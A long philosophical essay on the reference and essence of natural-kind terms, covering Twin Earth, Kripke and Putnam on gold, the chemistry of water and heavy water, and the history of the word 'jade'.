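In the first three rows, the traveller reasons correctly from a false belief. In the last row, both of his beliefs are true, but his reasoning is invalid. He believes that everything that is H2O is a compound of oxygen and that the liquid in the glass is XYZ, and he concludes that the liquid is a compound of oxygen, which does not follow. He has equivocated, as people do when they confuse a river bank with a bank that lends money. Anyone can notice the two senses of "bank" by thinking about them, but the traveller would need a chemist to discover his equivocation.

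Boghossian finds this disturbing because we normally assume a careful thinker can check by reflection whether a simple argument is valid. The same mistake can happen on Earth. "Robin" names different birds in England and the United States, so someone who moved from Kent to Ohio as a small child could draw conclusions about the birds on her lawn from her grandmother's stories about English robins.

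Burge replied in 1998 that the traveller need not be equivocating. When a person reasons from something he remembers, he normally keeps the remembered concept through the rest of the argument, much as a pronoun takes its reference from an earlier noun. The second premise then amounts to "the liquid in this glass is that same stuff", which is false, so the argument is valid and the traveller's mistake is about what is in the glass. An odd consequence is that "The liquid in this glass is water" is true when he says it to a thirsty guest but false when he uses it as the second premise.

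## Gold and atomic number 79: whether essence follows from reference

Kripke and Putnam explain how "gold" came to refer to a particular substance. Whether that substance could have been different is a further question. Every gold atom has 79 protons, so gold's atomic number is 79. Kripke holds that nothing without this atomic number could have been gold, which makes the number part of gold's essence, the properties a thing must have to be gold. In 1973 Putnam presented claims of this sort as startling consequences of the theory of reference. If he was right, anyone who accepts the causal picture of reference must also accept essences.

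### What gold could turn out to be

Kripke argues against Kant's view that gold must be yellow. In *Naming and Necessity*, he imagines that a peculiar atmosphere over South Africa, Russia and other mining regions has made a blue metal look yellow. If people found this out, he thinks, the newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that gold does not exist. Scientists could even find out that gold does not have atomic number 79, since the whole theory of protons could be mistaken.

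Suppose that scientists are right that gold has atomic number 79, and imagine that the mountains where we find gold had contained iron pyrites, or fool's gold, instead. People there might have called it "gold". Kripke thinks we should still say that it would not have been gold, and he would say the same of any lookalike with a different atomic structure. Gold's colour may also be necessary, if it follows from the atomic structure, although it is not part of what "gold" means.

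Gold could turn out to be a compound, but on Kripke's view, if it is in fact an element, it could not have been a compound. As with "water is H2O", the first claim concerns only our evidence. People with the same evidence could have been looking at a compound with all the properties then known to belong to gold, but that compound would not have been gold.

Kripke relies on his judgement about how to describe imaginary mountains, and he knows that some people judge differently. They think there could have been another form of gold, absent from the actual world, with a different structure. He is disinclined to agree, but says they can replace "gold" with "our gold" in his examples with little loss. They would then accept that atoms of our gold must have 79 protons but deny that this is true of gold in general.

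### From a rigid name to a necessary property

One might hope to prove Kripke's conclusion from the claim that "gold" is rigid:

1. "Gold" picks out the same substance in every possible situation in which it picks out anything.
2. So does "the element with atomic number 79".
3. Gold is the element with atomic number 79.
4. So gold is the element with atomic number 79 in every possible situation in which it exists.

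The argument is valid, and physics supports premise 3. But premise 2 is not simply a fact about language. "The inventor of bifocals" picks out Benjamin Franklin, but it would have picked out another person if that person had invented them instead. To know that "the element with atomic number 79" is different, we must already know that this element could not have had another number. We could instead stipulate that "Element 79" is a mere name for whichever element actually has that number. That would make premise 2 true, but the conclusion would be only that gold is necessarily the element we have named, not that it necessarily has 79 protons.

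The American philosopher Nathan Salmon, in *How Things Have to Be*, finds a similar gap in Putnam's argument. He works with water, but his reconstruction also fits gold. Suppose someone points at a pure gold ring:

1. Necessarily, a thing is gold if and only if it is a sample of the substance that this ring is actually a sample of.
2. This ring consists of atoms with 79 protons.
3. Necessarily, if any sample of a substance has a certain composition, then every sample of that substance has that composition in every possible situation.
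4. So, necessarily, all gold consists of atoms with 79 protons.

Premise 1 comes from Putnam's account of pointing, on which our actual sample sets the standard for every possible situation. Premise 2 comes from the laboratory. In symbols, with S for a substance, C for a composition and □ for "necessarily", premise 3 is:

□(some sample of S has C → □(every sample of S has C))

Putnam introduced this premise almost unnoticed when he explained "same liquid" as sharing important physical properties across possible worlds. Salmon objects that the premise, that a substance could not have had a different composition, is about substances, not about words. Two people could use "gold" in the same way, agree about which objects are gold, and accept the whole theory of reference, yet one of them might think that gold could have had a different composition. Nothing in the meaning of "gold" would show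 that person to be wrong. The premise may be true, and we may even be able to know it by reflection alone, but we would still have to add it to the theory of reference.

Even with the premise, the argument proves only that gold must have atomic number 79. Kripke also thinks that anything whose only element has atomic number 79 must be pure gold. To prove that, the argument would need the further premise that the same composition always makes the same substance.

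Salmon had raised a related objection in *How Not to Derive Essentialism from the Theory of Reference* (1979), against a footnote in which Kripke seemed to derive essentialism from rigid designation. Kripke answered that he had not meant to prove essentialism from the theory of reference alone in so short a note. According to Salmon, Putnam also conceded, at a 2011 conference for his 85th birthday, that his theory yields no non-trivial essentialism.

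### Putting composition into the definition

Penelope Mackie suggested a way to avoid the extra premise. Suppose the person pointing at a sample of water means "whatever has the same chemical composition as this" rather than "whatever is the same substance as this". Once chemists find that the sample is H2O, it follows that anything called "water" in that sense must be H2O. Scott Soames made a similar proposal, in which "water" applies to whatever has the properties that explain the samples' boiling point, clarity and other noticeable features.

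Salmon replies that these definitions give "water" a new meaning. He invents the word "waterchemistry" for the chemical composition of water, whatever it may be. Anything with waterchemistry must be H2O, but this is as trivial as saying that anything with the colour of a blue sample must be blue. This leaves open whether water itself must have waterchemistry, and calling the composition "water" hides that question.

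Salmon assumes that the ordinary word "gold" names a substance rather than a composition. The experiments on Twin Earth cases do not settle this, and some speakers may use the word as Mackie suggests. For them, it would be necessary that gold has atomic number 79, but only because they had decided to use the word for that composition, and they would have learned nothing about what the substance could have been.

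### Defending the premise on other grounds

Essentialists can still argue for the missing premise directly. In *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, Hendry (2006) argues from the history of chemistry that atomic number determines what the names of elements refer to. His argument is good support for using atomic number to decide which actual samples are gold. But how chemists sort actual samples does not by itself show that gold could not have had another atomic number.

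Tahko thinks philosophers have accepted the link between substance and microstructure on intuition alone. He thinks the best defence of it is to show that microstructures and full sets of chemical properties necessarily correspond one to one. Two substances could then never share one and differ in the other, so nobody would have to say whether composition or chemical behaviour makes a substance what it is. But essentialists could no longer use an exact chemical lookalike to persuade people that composition is what matters.

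Mumford (2005), in *Kinds, essences, powers*, accepts Salmon's objection and considers Brian Ellis's different argument that we should adopt essentialism for its philosophical benefits. Mumford doubts that these benefits are real. Pelman, in *Theoretical identities may not be necessary*, is sceptical for another reason. He argues that "water is H2O" is necessary on one criterion of identity and contingent on another, and that we do not know which criterion holds.

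Haukioja (2014), in *On deriving essentialism from the theory of reference*, reports fairly wide agreement with Salmon that the premise has to come from outside the theory of reference, but argues that there is another attractive explanation of why such identities are necessary.

### Necessity by convention

The American philosopher Alan Sidelle thinks that human conventions make it necessary that gold has atomic number 79. In his doctoral dissertation, *Necessity and Essence* (1986), he proposes that these conventions include general "principles of individuation", which are rules for what counts as the same thing or the same kind. For gold, the rule might be that whatever atomic number the stuff actually has, nothing without it counts as gold in any possible situation. Scientists discover that the number is 79, and the rule, which does not itself specify a number, makes their discovery a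 necessary truth.

Sidelle's view explains why we need experiments to discover what is necessary. That need had seemed to be the best evidence that necessity is part of the world. He also argues that only conventionalism can explain how we know what is necessary. Physicists can count the protons in actual gold, but they cannot examine gold in merely possible situations. If we made the rule for those situations ourselves, it is easy to explain how we know it.

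One objection to conventionalism is that it seems to imply gold would have had a different essence if people had had different conventions. A conventionalist can reply that we apply our own rule when we describe other possible situations, including those in which people use the word differently. González Varela (2021) discusses a stronger reply by Sidelle, that conventionalists can escape the objection only if they treat objects themselves as products of convention. González Varela argues that Sidelle has not shown they must do this.

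A critic can also say that conventions determine what a sentence means, but not whether it is true. On this view, we decided what "gold" and "necessarily" mean, but whether gold necessarily has 79 protons depends on the world. Conventionalists have to deny that there is any such fact beyond our conventions. *Conventionalism* (Livingstone-Banks and Sidelle, 2024) defends their position against a range of objections and also applies it to individuals, using "Obama is human" as an example.

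The disagreement between Kripke and Sidelle matters to someone deciding how to use an old word. If Kripke is right, a community that calls a lookalike "gold" may be mistaken about what gold is. On Sidelle's view, a community with a different rule for applying the word means something different by it but has made no mistake about nature.

### How Putnam parted from Kripke

Hacking (2007) argues in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same* that what philosophers often call "the Kripke-Putnam theory" was two theories, which he sums up as "essence for Kripke, and interest for Putnam". Kripke started from questions about necessity, while Putnam wanted scientists with different theories to be able to talk about the same things. Putnam borrowed possible worlds and rigid designation from Kripke for a few pages in 1975, but Hacking thinks we could delete those pages without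 affecting anything Putnam later believed, since Twin Earth was a planet in the actual universe.

By the early 1980s, Putnam thought it "far too strong" to claim that water is H2O in all possible worlds. He imagined a world in which water existed only as H6O3 molecules. Hacking is not persuaded, because H6O3 still has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom, and a more careful statement of water's composition would cover it.

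Putnam's later reason, from 1990, is better. He proposed that two samples are the same substance if and only if they obey the same laws of nature. Composition became the test for sameness of substance because it explains why different substances obey different laws. But the test depends on our laws. Under other laws, atoms with 79 protons might behave nothing like gold, and the test does not settle whether they would still be gold. Putnam concluded that the question of what it takes to be water in all possible worlds "makes no sense at all". He kept physical necessity, which concerns what the laws of nature require, and rejected the metaphysical necessity that Kripke had claimed for gold.

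Putnam also applied his earlier point about interests to iron, which is ordinarily a mixture of isotopes, atoms with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. He said that whether a sample of a single isotope is the same substance as ordinary iron may depend on our interests, which he called "the sort of talk Kripke hates."

Hacking gives the example of aqua regia, a mixture of one part nitric acid with three or four parts hydrochloric acid. It dissolves gold, which neither acid can do alone. Alchemists cared about that power for almost a thousand years, and they counted two batches as the same liquid if both had it. A strict essentialist would say that a mixture in such loose proportions is not a natural kind. But the name could still have passed from speaker to speaker just as "gold" did. This supports Salmon's point, since we can explain how "aqua regia" refers without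 assuming that the liquid has an essence.

Putnam still said that water could not have been anything but H2O, given that we intend to count a liquid as water only if it has the same composition as our samples. But he held that this "essence" comes from how we use the word and is not built into the world. This view is close to Sidelle's, although Sidelle speaks of conventions rather than intentions.

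### Twin Earth without essences

Putnam never gave up his verdict on Twin Earth. In 1990 he still thought that a scientist who discovered the composition of XYZ should say it had turned out not to be water. In *Externalism without Essentialism*, McDowell argues that Putnam was no longer entitled to this verdict, for two reasons.

For Putnam, composition matters because it explains how substances behave. McDowell cites the philosopher Erik Curiel, who points out that physicists can calculate water's viscosity, specific heat and many other properties from its molecular properties. If a different compound behaved the same in all these respects, quantum theory would be wrong. Discovering XYZ would therefore undermine the theories that gave chemists their reason to classify substances by composition. Kripke could still say that XYZ lacks water's essence, but Putnam had given up that answer.

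McDowell thinks we might not know whether to call XYZ water, and that there might be no fact about what we should say. He compares the case to one from the British philosopher J. L. Austin, in which a bird we have carefully identified as a goldfinch explodes or starts quoting Virginia Woolf. In the terms used here, "water" has open texture.

This argument works only if XYZ matches water in every large-scale property, which Putnam's story does not require. If XYZ differed from water in the laboratory, its composition could explain the differences, and chemists would have an excellent reason to distinguish the two without appealing to essences.

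McDowell's second argument, which does not depend on an exact lookalike, starts from Putnam's admission that he needed one notion of "same substance" rather than a different one for each science. But if sameness depends on interests, different sciences will have different notions of it. In the theory of fluid flow, liquids with the same values for properties such as viscosity count as the same fluid, whatever they consist of, while chemists ask about composition. Putnam can reply that his verdict is meant for chemists, but he also applied it to Oscar, who lived in 1750 and was not a chemist.

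McDowell also mentions some evidence, from the historian G. E. R. Lloyd, that early speakers did not intend the reference of such words to depend on composition. Aristotle reported that heating seawater and collecting the vapour gives drinkable water, and he used the same Greek word for the colourless, tasteless liquid he collected from heated wine, although that liquid contained some alcohol. Lloyd warns that simply calling this a mistake reads a modern notion of pure substances into Aristotle. Putnam could answer that Aristotle would have withdrawn the word if he had known about the alcohol, but we have no record of what he would have said.

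If McDowell is right, externalists also lose the guarantee Putnam most wanted, that scientists keep referring to the same things when their theories change. Semantic externalism survives, since a goldsmith can still intend "gold" to cover whatever shares the composition of her samples. But her intention determines what the word covers, and a jeweller who cares only about colour and lustre may use it for more substances.

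## Water in the laboratory: whether water is H2O

Putnam took the formula H2O from what he called "high school chemistry" and knew he was simplifying. Hoefer and Martí (2018), in *Water has a microstructural essence after all*, point out that in 1975 he gave the extension of "water" as all wholes consisting of H2O molecules, "or something like that". If microstructure always determined what "water" referred to, all water should share some microstructure. Philosophers who agree about the chemistry of water still disagree about whether it does.

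### From element to H2O

Until the 1780s, most natural philosophers counted water as an element. Antoine Lavoisier and others then proposed that it was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. Chemists took much longer to agree on the formula, as the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in *Is Water H2O?*. John Dalton, who published his atomic theory in 1808, thought the formula was HO.

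Water contains about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. That ratio fits HO if an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom, and H2O if it weighs sixteen times as much. Nobody could weigh or count single atoms, so the ratio alone could not show which formula was right. Amedeo Avogadro argued for H2O because two litres of hydrogen combine with one litre of oxygen, and he assumed that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules. According to *How do you know that water is H2O?* (Chang 2015), chemists promptly rejected Avogadro's formula and did not widely adopt it for another fifty years. Evidence from organic chemistry helped to persuade them, though John Dalton never gave up HO.

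Chang draws a pluralist conclusion from this history. According to a review in Chemistry World, he thinks chemists gave up the phlogiston theory too early, and that any serious scientific topic should allow more than one rationally justified treatment. But pluralism about theories does not make the word "water" ambiguous. Dalton and Avogadro disagreed about water's formula but could still have agreed about which bottles in a laboratory held water.

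The formula also contains less information about structure than it seems to. Needham (2000) notes in *What is water?* that chemists could read H2O as giving the proportions in which the elements combine, without believing in atoms.

### What is in the glass

In an H2O molecule, the two hydrogen atoms have a slight positive charge and the oxygen atom a slight negative one. Each hydrogen atom therefore attracts the oxygen of a neighbouring molecule, an attraction called a hydrogen bond. In the liquid, hydrogen bonds link molecules into clusters, some with a structure similar to ice, which form and break up within trillionths of a second. These bonds are why water boils at a much higher temperature than hydrogen sulphide, which boils at about −60 °C even though its molecules are nearly twice as heavy.

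The molecules also react with each other. One passes a proton, which is the nucleus of a hydrogen atom, to another:

2 H2O ⇌ H3O+ + OH−

The products are a hydronium ion (H3O+) and a hydroxide ion (OH−), which soon recombine while other pairs form elsewhere. At 25 °C, a litre of pure water contains about 55 moles of H2O and 10⁻⁷ moles of each ion, a mole being about 6 × 10²³ particles. The ratio of hydronium ions to molecules is therefore

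10⁻⁷ / 55 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁹,

or about one ion for every 550 million molecules. That is a tiny proportion, but a single drop still contains about three trillion ions of each type. The numbers rise with temperature, to roughly seven times as many at the boiling point.

Protons also move through the liquid in a relay, known as the Grotthuss mechanism. A hydronium ion passes a proton to its neighbour, the neighbour passes a different proton to the next molecule, and the charge travels further than any single proton does. Because of these exchanges, a hydrogen nucleus stays with the same oxygen atom for only about a thousandth of a second, so the glass holds no lasting set of H2O molecules.

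Hendry argues against treating water as a collection of H2O molecules and its ions as impurities. Pure water's weak conductivity comes from its ions. If they were impurities, the conductivity that chemists measure would belong to a solution and not to water. Similarly, if ice is solid water, it is hard to see why small ice-like clusters in the liquid would not be water too.

### Structure, behaviour or ingredients

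Häggqvist and Wikforss use facts like these to argue against micro-essentialism. They argue that H2O is a composition, not a structure, and that composition does not always identify a substance. Ethanol and dimethyl ether, for example, share the formula C2H6O, but ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at −25 °C. This objection has little force for water, because no other compound shares its formula. Their more serious objection is that the arrangement of molecules, ions and clusters in water changes with temperature and pressure. They therefore think water has many structures and no single one that makes it water.

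If so, something else has to explain why we count all these arrangements as one substance. Needham thinks it is how the substance behaves in bulk, as described by thermodynamics, the theory of heat and energy. One of his tests is the phase rule of the American physicist Willard Gibbs. Suppose a closed system contains c substances in f phases, such as solid, liquid and gas. The number of quantities, such as temperature and pressure, that can vary independently while the phases stay in balance is

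c − f + 2.

Water alone is a single component (c = 1), so when only vapour is present, temperature and pressure can vary independently. When liquid and vapour are both present, only one of the two can vary independently, so each temperature has its own vapour pressure. When ice, liquid and vapour are all present, neither can vary, and the three stay in balance only at 0.01 °C and 4.58 millimetres of mercury. This pattern shows that the system contains one substance, and the particular temperatures and pressures show which substance it is.

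Needham's other test for whether two samples are the same substance is whether mixing them raises their entropy. Entropy rises by a definite amount when two different substances mix, however similar they are, but does not rise when two samples of the same substance mix. For equal amounts of two different ideal gases, the rise is R ln 2 per mole of the mixture, or about 5.8 joules per kelvin.

Hendry (2023), in *Structure, essence and existence in chemistry*, replies that the mixing test often distinguishes substances too finely. Hydrogen gas contains two forms of the hydrogen molecule, which differ only in whether the spins of their two nuclei are aligned and readily turn into each other. By the mixing test they are two substances, but chemists recognise only one. Hendry also notes that textbooks call water's boiling point abnormally high, which he takes to mean that chemists can imagine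 water boiling at some other temperature. This argument is weaker, because the textbooks may only be comparing water with similar compounds.

Hendry proposes that water is the substance that forms when H2O molecules come together and interact. He compares the molecules to eggs in a cake, since they are ingredients and some of them get used up. The hydrogen and oxygen must survive, however, because a nuclear reaction might in theory turn an H2O molecule into a neon atom, and Hendry does not want neon to count as water. He does count a single H2O molecule as water. Needham disagrees, because a single molecule has no temperature and cannot quench thirst.

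Hoefer and Martí defend a similar view, stressing that water settles into a predictable state under given conditions. If someone filled a bucket with nothing but separate H2O molecules, the usual ions and clusters would soon appear. They hold that water's essence is to consist predominantly of H2O molecules in whatever arrangement the molecules settle into, and they call the changing clusters "fine-print details".

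Häggqvist (2022), in *No, water (still) doesn't have a microstructural essence*, objects that those details explain most of water's behaviour. To explain why water boils at 100 °C, a chemist has to describe how the molecules interact, and researchers still have several rival models of the liquid's structure. Hoefer and Martí say that water at a given temperature and pressure has a structure that can be specified. Häggqvist answers that one could say the same of "the microstructure of Borneo". Hendry can reply that the shape and charges of the H2O molecule help cause water's behaviour in bulk, and not the other way round. But temperature and pressure also help determine which clusters form, so the single molecule is not the only cause.

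An essentialist could instead define water by listing every arrangement. In *Messy Chemical Kinds*, Havstad suggests that the list might include a single H2O molecule, a gas of them, a characteristic mixture of H2O, hydronium and hydroxide, and hydrogen-bonded molecules in any of the ten or more crystal forms of ice. She thinks such a definition can work but doubts that it is the simple essence philosophers had in mind, since a law about water might hold for one item on the list and fail for another. She also argues that water is a poor guide to other chemical kinds, because samples of concrete differ in the elements they contain, and so do variants of what biochemists count as the same protein. Hendry replies that concrete is a mixture and therefore not a chemical substance, but this does not address the proteins.

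Hendry's recipe has the advantage over Havstad's list of covering ice, steam and the liquid in one phrase. But it identifies water by what it forms from, so someone could accept it and still agree with Häggqvist that water has no single structure. This may not matter much for what the word applies to, since all these philosophers would classify a sample of pure liquid, ice or steam in the same way. They disagree about a liquid whose molecules are H2O by one way of counting and not by another.

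### Heavy water

Deuterium, which Harold Urey and two colleagues reported in 1932, has a neutron in its nucleus as well as a proton, making it about twice as heavy as ordinary hydrogen. Heavy water, or deuterium oxide (D2O), is the nearest thing chemists have to Putnam's XYZ.

| | Ordinary water | Heavy water |
|---|---|---|
| Density at 25 °C | 0.997 g/ml | 1.104 g/ml |
| Melting point | 0.0 °C | 3.8 °C |
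| Boiling point | 100.0 °C | 101.4 °C |
| Taste | none | faintly sweet |

Heavy water looks like ordinary water, and a person can safely drink a glass of it. But its ice sinks in ordinary water, and it is dangerous as a replacement for ordinary water. Hendry says it slows various metabolic processes by a factor of six or seven, which is enough to kill fish. Rats that drink only heavy water die when it makes up about half the water in their bodies.

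Heavy water (D2O) and ordinary water are different substances by Needham's mixing test. Hendry considers them the same substance, because deuterium has the same number of protons as ordinary hydrogen and so counts as hydrogen. Hoefer and Martí, who defend a microstructural essence, say that heavy water should perhaps count as a different substance. They all know the microstructure of both liquids and still disagree, so the view that microstructure determines the substance is incomplete until someone says which microstructural differences matter.

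LaPorte responds to Putnam's story with one about heavy water. He imagines scientists who leave Earth before anyone knows about isotopes and reach a planet whose rivers and lakes contain D2O. Fish they brought from Earth soon die in the liquid, and the scientists conclude that it is not water. Meanwhile, chemists on Earth discover deuterium and decide to call its oxide a kind of water. LaPorte thinks that neither group has made a mistake, because earlier use of "water" did not settle whether the word applied to D2O. If he is right, "water" had open texture, and the chemists on Earth were deciding how to use the word as well as discovering something about the liquid.

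Hendry argues that "hydrogen" covered deuterium from the start. Lavoisier used the names of elements to explain how compounds behave, and that behaviour depends overwhelmingly on the number of protons. His methods of making hydrogen would also have collected light and heavy atoms alike. Hendry concludes that heavy water is water, provided that the same interests govern the names of compounds. Chemists' interests may well govern their own use of "water", but the word is much older than chemistry, and other people who used it had different concerns. A fishmonger in 1750, for example, would have had good reason to care that heavy water kills fish.

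In *Dwatery ocean* (*Philosophy*, 2012), Massimi makes two objections to LaPorte. She uses "dwater" for deuterium oxide when it is not counted as a kind of water. Her first objection is that dwater lacks the scientific credibility of heavy water. Chemists already classified elements by their number of protons, and deuterium is so rare in nature, at about 150 parts per million, that nobody on Earth had a typical sample to name. This explains why chemists counted deuterium oxide as a kind of water, but it has less force against LaPorte's travellers, who have rivers of D2O to name and have never heard of isotopes.

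Her second objection is that "dwater" does not support predictions about new samples. She draws on a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose "grue" applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we need some reason to predict that the next one will be green. Massimi argues that "dwater" faces a similar problem unless we assume that a liquid is dwater if and only if it is D2O. LaPorte rejects this sort of assumption in Putnam's account of "water". He claims that "water" had no such precise rule before chemists knew about isotopes. But he could accept the assumption for "dwater", as a rule the travellers adopt once they know the chemistry.

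The rarity of D2O also weakens Cohen's reply to the critics of Twin Earth that one part in 6,500 of the water on Earth had always been heavy water. That figure is the share of hydrogen atoms that are deuterium, and nearly all of these are in molecules with one deuterium atom and one ordinary hydrogen atom. Only about one molecule in forty million is D2O. Even if the figure were right, a trace of heavy water in the samples would not be enough. Under Kripke's rule for gold, a few odd items in the original sample were never gold, so the few heavy water molecules in the lakes need not have been water.

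Some well-informed chemists did disagree soon after the discovery. In the 1930s the German chemist Ida Noddack argued that ordinary hydrogen and deuterium are not chemically identical, because electrolysis separates them, and she proposed a system of about 260 "isotope-elements". Her colleagues had good reasons not to adopt it, notably that deuterium is an extreme case and the isotopes of heavier elements behave much more alike. But these reasons don't show that the chemists had no choice, so the episode fits LaPorte's account at least as well as Hendry's.

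### Ice, tea and a salt lake

Needham points out that "water" now has two senses, one for the liquid alone and one for the substance in any form. Ice is water only in the second sense. Around 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black still thought that melting was a chemical change, in which ice combined with caloric, a supposed substance of heat, to become water. When chemists began to identify compounds by their composition, they concluded that ice, water and steam were one substance. This was a merge, and chemists re-extended "water" to cover all three. In daily life people kept three words, and "water" can still mean only the liquid.

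Other uses of the word do not require a further sense. *Is H20 a Liquid* (2023) discusses the sentence "Water is refreshing", which seems true even though dirty or scalding water is not refreshing. The paper proposes that the sentence is about normal liquid water, and that context determines what counts as normal. On this account, a polluted river contains water that is abnormal for drinking, and "water" needs no separate meaning that excludes it.

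It is harder to say how impure a liquid can be and still be water. Putnam once proposed a limit of 20% impurities, but Massimi reports LaPorte's objection that the Great Salt Lake contains 28%. A limit high enough to include the lake would also count jellyfish, tomatoes and human infants as water. No other limit would do much better, since any that included sea water, which is about 96.5% H2O, would also include tea, which is more than 99% H2O.

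A chemist can avoid the problem by saying that tea, sea water and the lake are all mixtures that contain water. But by this strict standard tap water is also only a mixture that contains water, and people who call it water are not making a mistake about chemistry. As Malt's ratings suggested, a liquid's source and use also affect whether people call it water.

For this reason, some philosophers deny that the everyday kind and the chemical kind are the same. Weisberg's *Water is not H2O*, a philosophical paper that shares its title with Malt's experimental one, discusses the assumption that "water" in ordinary speech corresponds to a chemical kind. Externalists need this assumption to hold that chemists can discover what the ordinary word applies to. If it is false, chemists can learn everything about H2O without learning whether tea is water. The philosopher of chemistry Jaap van Brakel also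 denies that water's microstructure is what makes it water, though he accepts that it may explain some of water's properties.

Hendry, who argues that water has a microstructural essence, accepts part of this criticism. He doubts that many ordinary names of substances have an extension, because people use them in too many incompatible ways. He therefore bases his case on how chemists classify and make substances rather than on what people meant by "water". If he is right, chemists know what their word covers, but Oscar's word in 1750 may not have had a definite extension.

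## Jade: one word, two minerals, and then more

In one short paragraph of *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam notes that "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. He offers it as a real counterpart to his imagined case in which Earth has plenty of both H2O and XYZ, and "water" applies to both. He thinks that the two minerals' different microstructures produce the same texture, and he adds that "the Chinese do not recognize a difference", though this last claim is probably false.

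### What the two stones consist of

Jadeite and nephrite are both silicates, which means that they contain silicon and oxygen, but they contain different metals. The archaeologist Barnes (2018), in *Understanding Chinese jade in a world context*, compares nephrite with the rock that jadeite forms:

| | Nephrite | Jadeite rock |
|---|---|---|
| Main metals | calcium, magnesium, iron | sodium, aluminium |
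| Formula of the main mineral | Ca2(Mg,Fe)5Si8O22(OH)2 | NaAlSi2O6 |
| Mineral group | amphibole | pyroxene |
| Crystals | matted fibres | interlocking blocks or fans |
| Density | 2.9–3.01 g/cm³ | 3.3–3.6 g/cm³ |
| Hardness (Mohs scale) | 6–6.5 | 6–7 |

Both stones are very tough because their crystals interlock. A hammer blow seldom breaks them, and carvers can cut them into thin, intricate shapes. But they are easier to tell apart than Putnam suggests. Nephrite feels silky, and Hughes, in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, describes its lustre as waxy and that of fine jadeite as almost glassy. Jadeite is also 10 to 25 percent denser. It therefore resembles nephrite much less closely than XYZ resembles water.

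### How Europeans came to say "jade"

Spaniards who reached Mexico and Central America in the sixteenth century saw people wearing polished green stones. Nicolás Monardes, a physician in Seville who never crossed the Atlantic, wrote in 1565 that the stones helped with diseases of the kidneys. He called them *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the loin". Some later writers say that the Aztecs had told the Spanish about such cures, but Liu, Hughes and colleagues (2025) found no direct evidence of this in *Broken Bangle*, their history of the names of jade. In 1574 a translator put the phrase into Latin as *lapis nephriticus*, from the Greek word for kidney, and "nephrite" comes from this Latin name.

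"Jade" comes from the Spanish phrase through a French mistake. In letters of 1633, the French writer Vincent Voiture called the stone *l'ejade*, a feminine noun. By 1667 writers had divided the word in the wrong place and made it masculine, giving *le jade*. The lexicographer James Murray worked this out in 1900. The American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, an excerpt from a book co-written by one of its curators, attributes the change to a misprint in a translation from Spanish.

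The stone from the Americas was jadeite. According to AMNH, the supply had ended by the mid-seventeenth century, and Europeans forgot the stone but remembered its name. They then used the name for the material of the many carvings arriving from China, which was mostly nephrite.

Sources disagree about who gave nephrite its scientific name. AMNH credits the German geologist A. G. Werner, in 1780. In a passage that Hughes quotes, Hacking's *The contingencies of ambiguity* (2007) credits the Swede Axel von Cronstedt, who wrote "Nephrit" in 1758. Cronstedt's work appeared in German in 1780, which may explain AMNH's date. Liu and colleagues say the French chemist Alexis Damour applied the name to the Chinese stone in the 1840s. But the paper they quote mentions "nephritic jade" as an existing term, and Damour proposed classifying the stone as compact tremolite. Cronstedt therefore has the best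 claim, although Hacking thinks it only probable that mineralogists of the period had samples of what we now call nephrite.

Damour's analyses separated the two stones. In 1846 he published a study of a white "oriental jade", which he found was an amphibole close to the mineral tremolite. After British and French soldiers looted the Summer Palace outside Beijing in 1860, bright green carvings began to reach Paris. Damour wanted to know whether this green jade differed from the white in more than colour, and in 1863 he reported that it was a different mineral, which he named *jadéite*. In 1881 he found that jadeite from Burma and the original stone from the Americas were the same mineral.

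"Jade" and "nephrite" thus both began as names for American jadeite, and Damour's new word, "jadeite", went to the stone that both had first named. This is awkward for a simple theory of baptism, on which "jade" applies to whatever is the same kind as the first samples. Chinese nephrite would then never have been jade, and Europeans would have been wrong about it for some two hundred years. Nobody seems to have drawn that conclusion. A causal theorist can say that the word changed its reference, as "Madagascar" did, but then has to explain when later samples replace the original ones. As Hacking's title suggests, much of this history was accidental. Europeans might apply "jade" to different stones today if Monardes had not believed that jade cured kidney ailments.

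### How a Burmese stone became jade in China

People in China have carved nephrite for at least eight thousand years. The Chinese word *yù*, usually translated as "jade", has one of the oldest written characters in the language. For about three thousand years the most prized *yù* has been a creamy white nephrite from the rivers near Hetian, in what is now Xinjiang.

Jadeite reached China much later. Burma may have supplied small amounts from the thirteenth century onwards. The historian Sun Laichen found that by 1719 people in Yunnan, the Chinese province on the Burmese border, were calling the Burmese stone *fei cui*, which also means "kingfisher". Liu and colleagues write that the Qianlong emperor sent armies between 1765 and 1790 to capture the mines, and that after the armies were defeated, Chinese merchants bought the stone from Kachin traders instead. Barnes dates the start of commercial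 imports to 1784.

The Qing scholar Ji Yun (1724–1805) wrote that people at first treated the *fei cui* of Yunnan as a mere stone rather than as jade, like the dull yellow Lantian jade, with "jade" added to its name as a suffix. By the time he was writing, in the 1790s or just before, it had become a precious jade and cost far more than "real jade". Liu and colleagues generated most of their translations with ChatGPT, so we should not rely too heavily on the exact wording. But if the translation is roughly right, the passage describes how speakers treated the substance while it was still new to them.

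### Three readings of the history

| Reading | What happened | What it implies for Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam | Speakers used one word for two minerals and saw no difference. | A word can cover two kinds if both are among the local samples. XYZ is still not water, because our lakes contained none. |
| LaPorte | Speakers used the word for one mineral, met a second, knew it was different and included it. | A community that discovers XYZ may call it water without making a mistake. |
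| Barnes, and Liu and colleagues | *Yù* covered many kinds of fine stone. | *Yù* is more like "gem" than "water", so the case does not test Putnam's verdict. |

Putnam's reading does not fit the Chinese. According to Hughes, they knew the Burmese stone was different from Hetian jade and gave it its own name. Putnam's reading fits Europeans around 1860 much better, since they called both the white and the green carvings jade before anyone had analysed the green ones. After 1863 they learned these were two minerals and kept the word for both. Putnam can therefore keep his point about mixed samples if he applies it to European speakers instead of Chinese ones.

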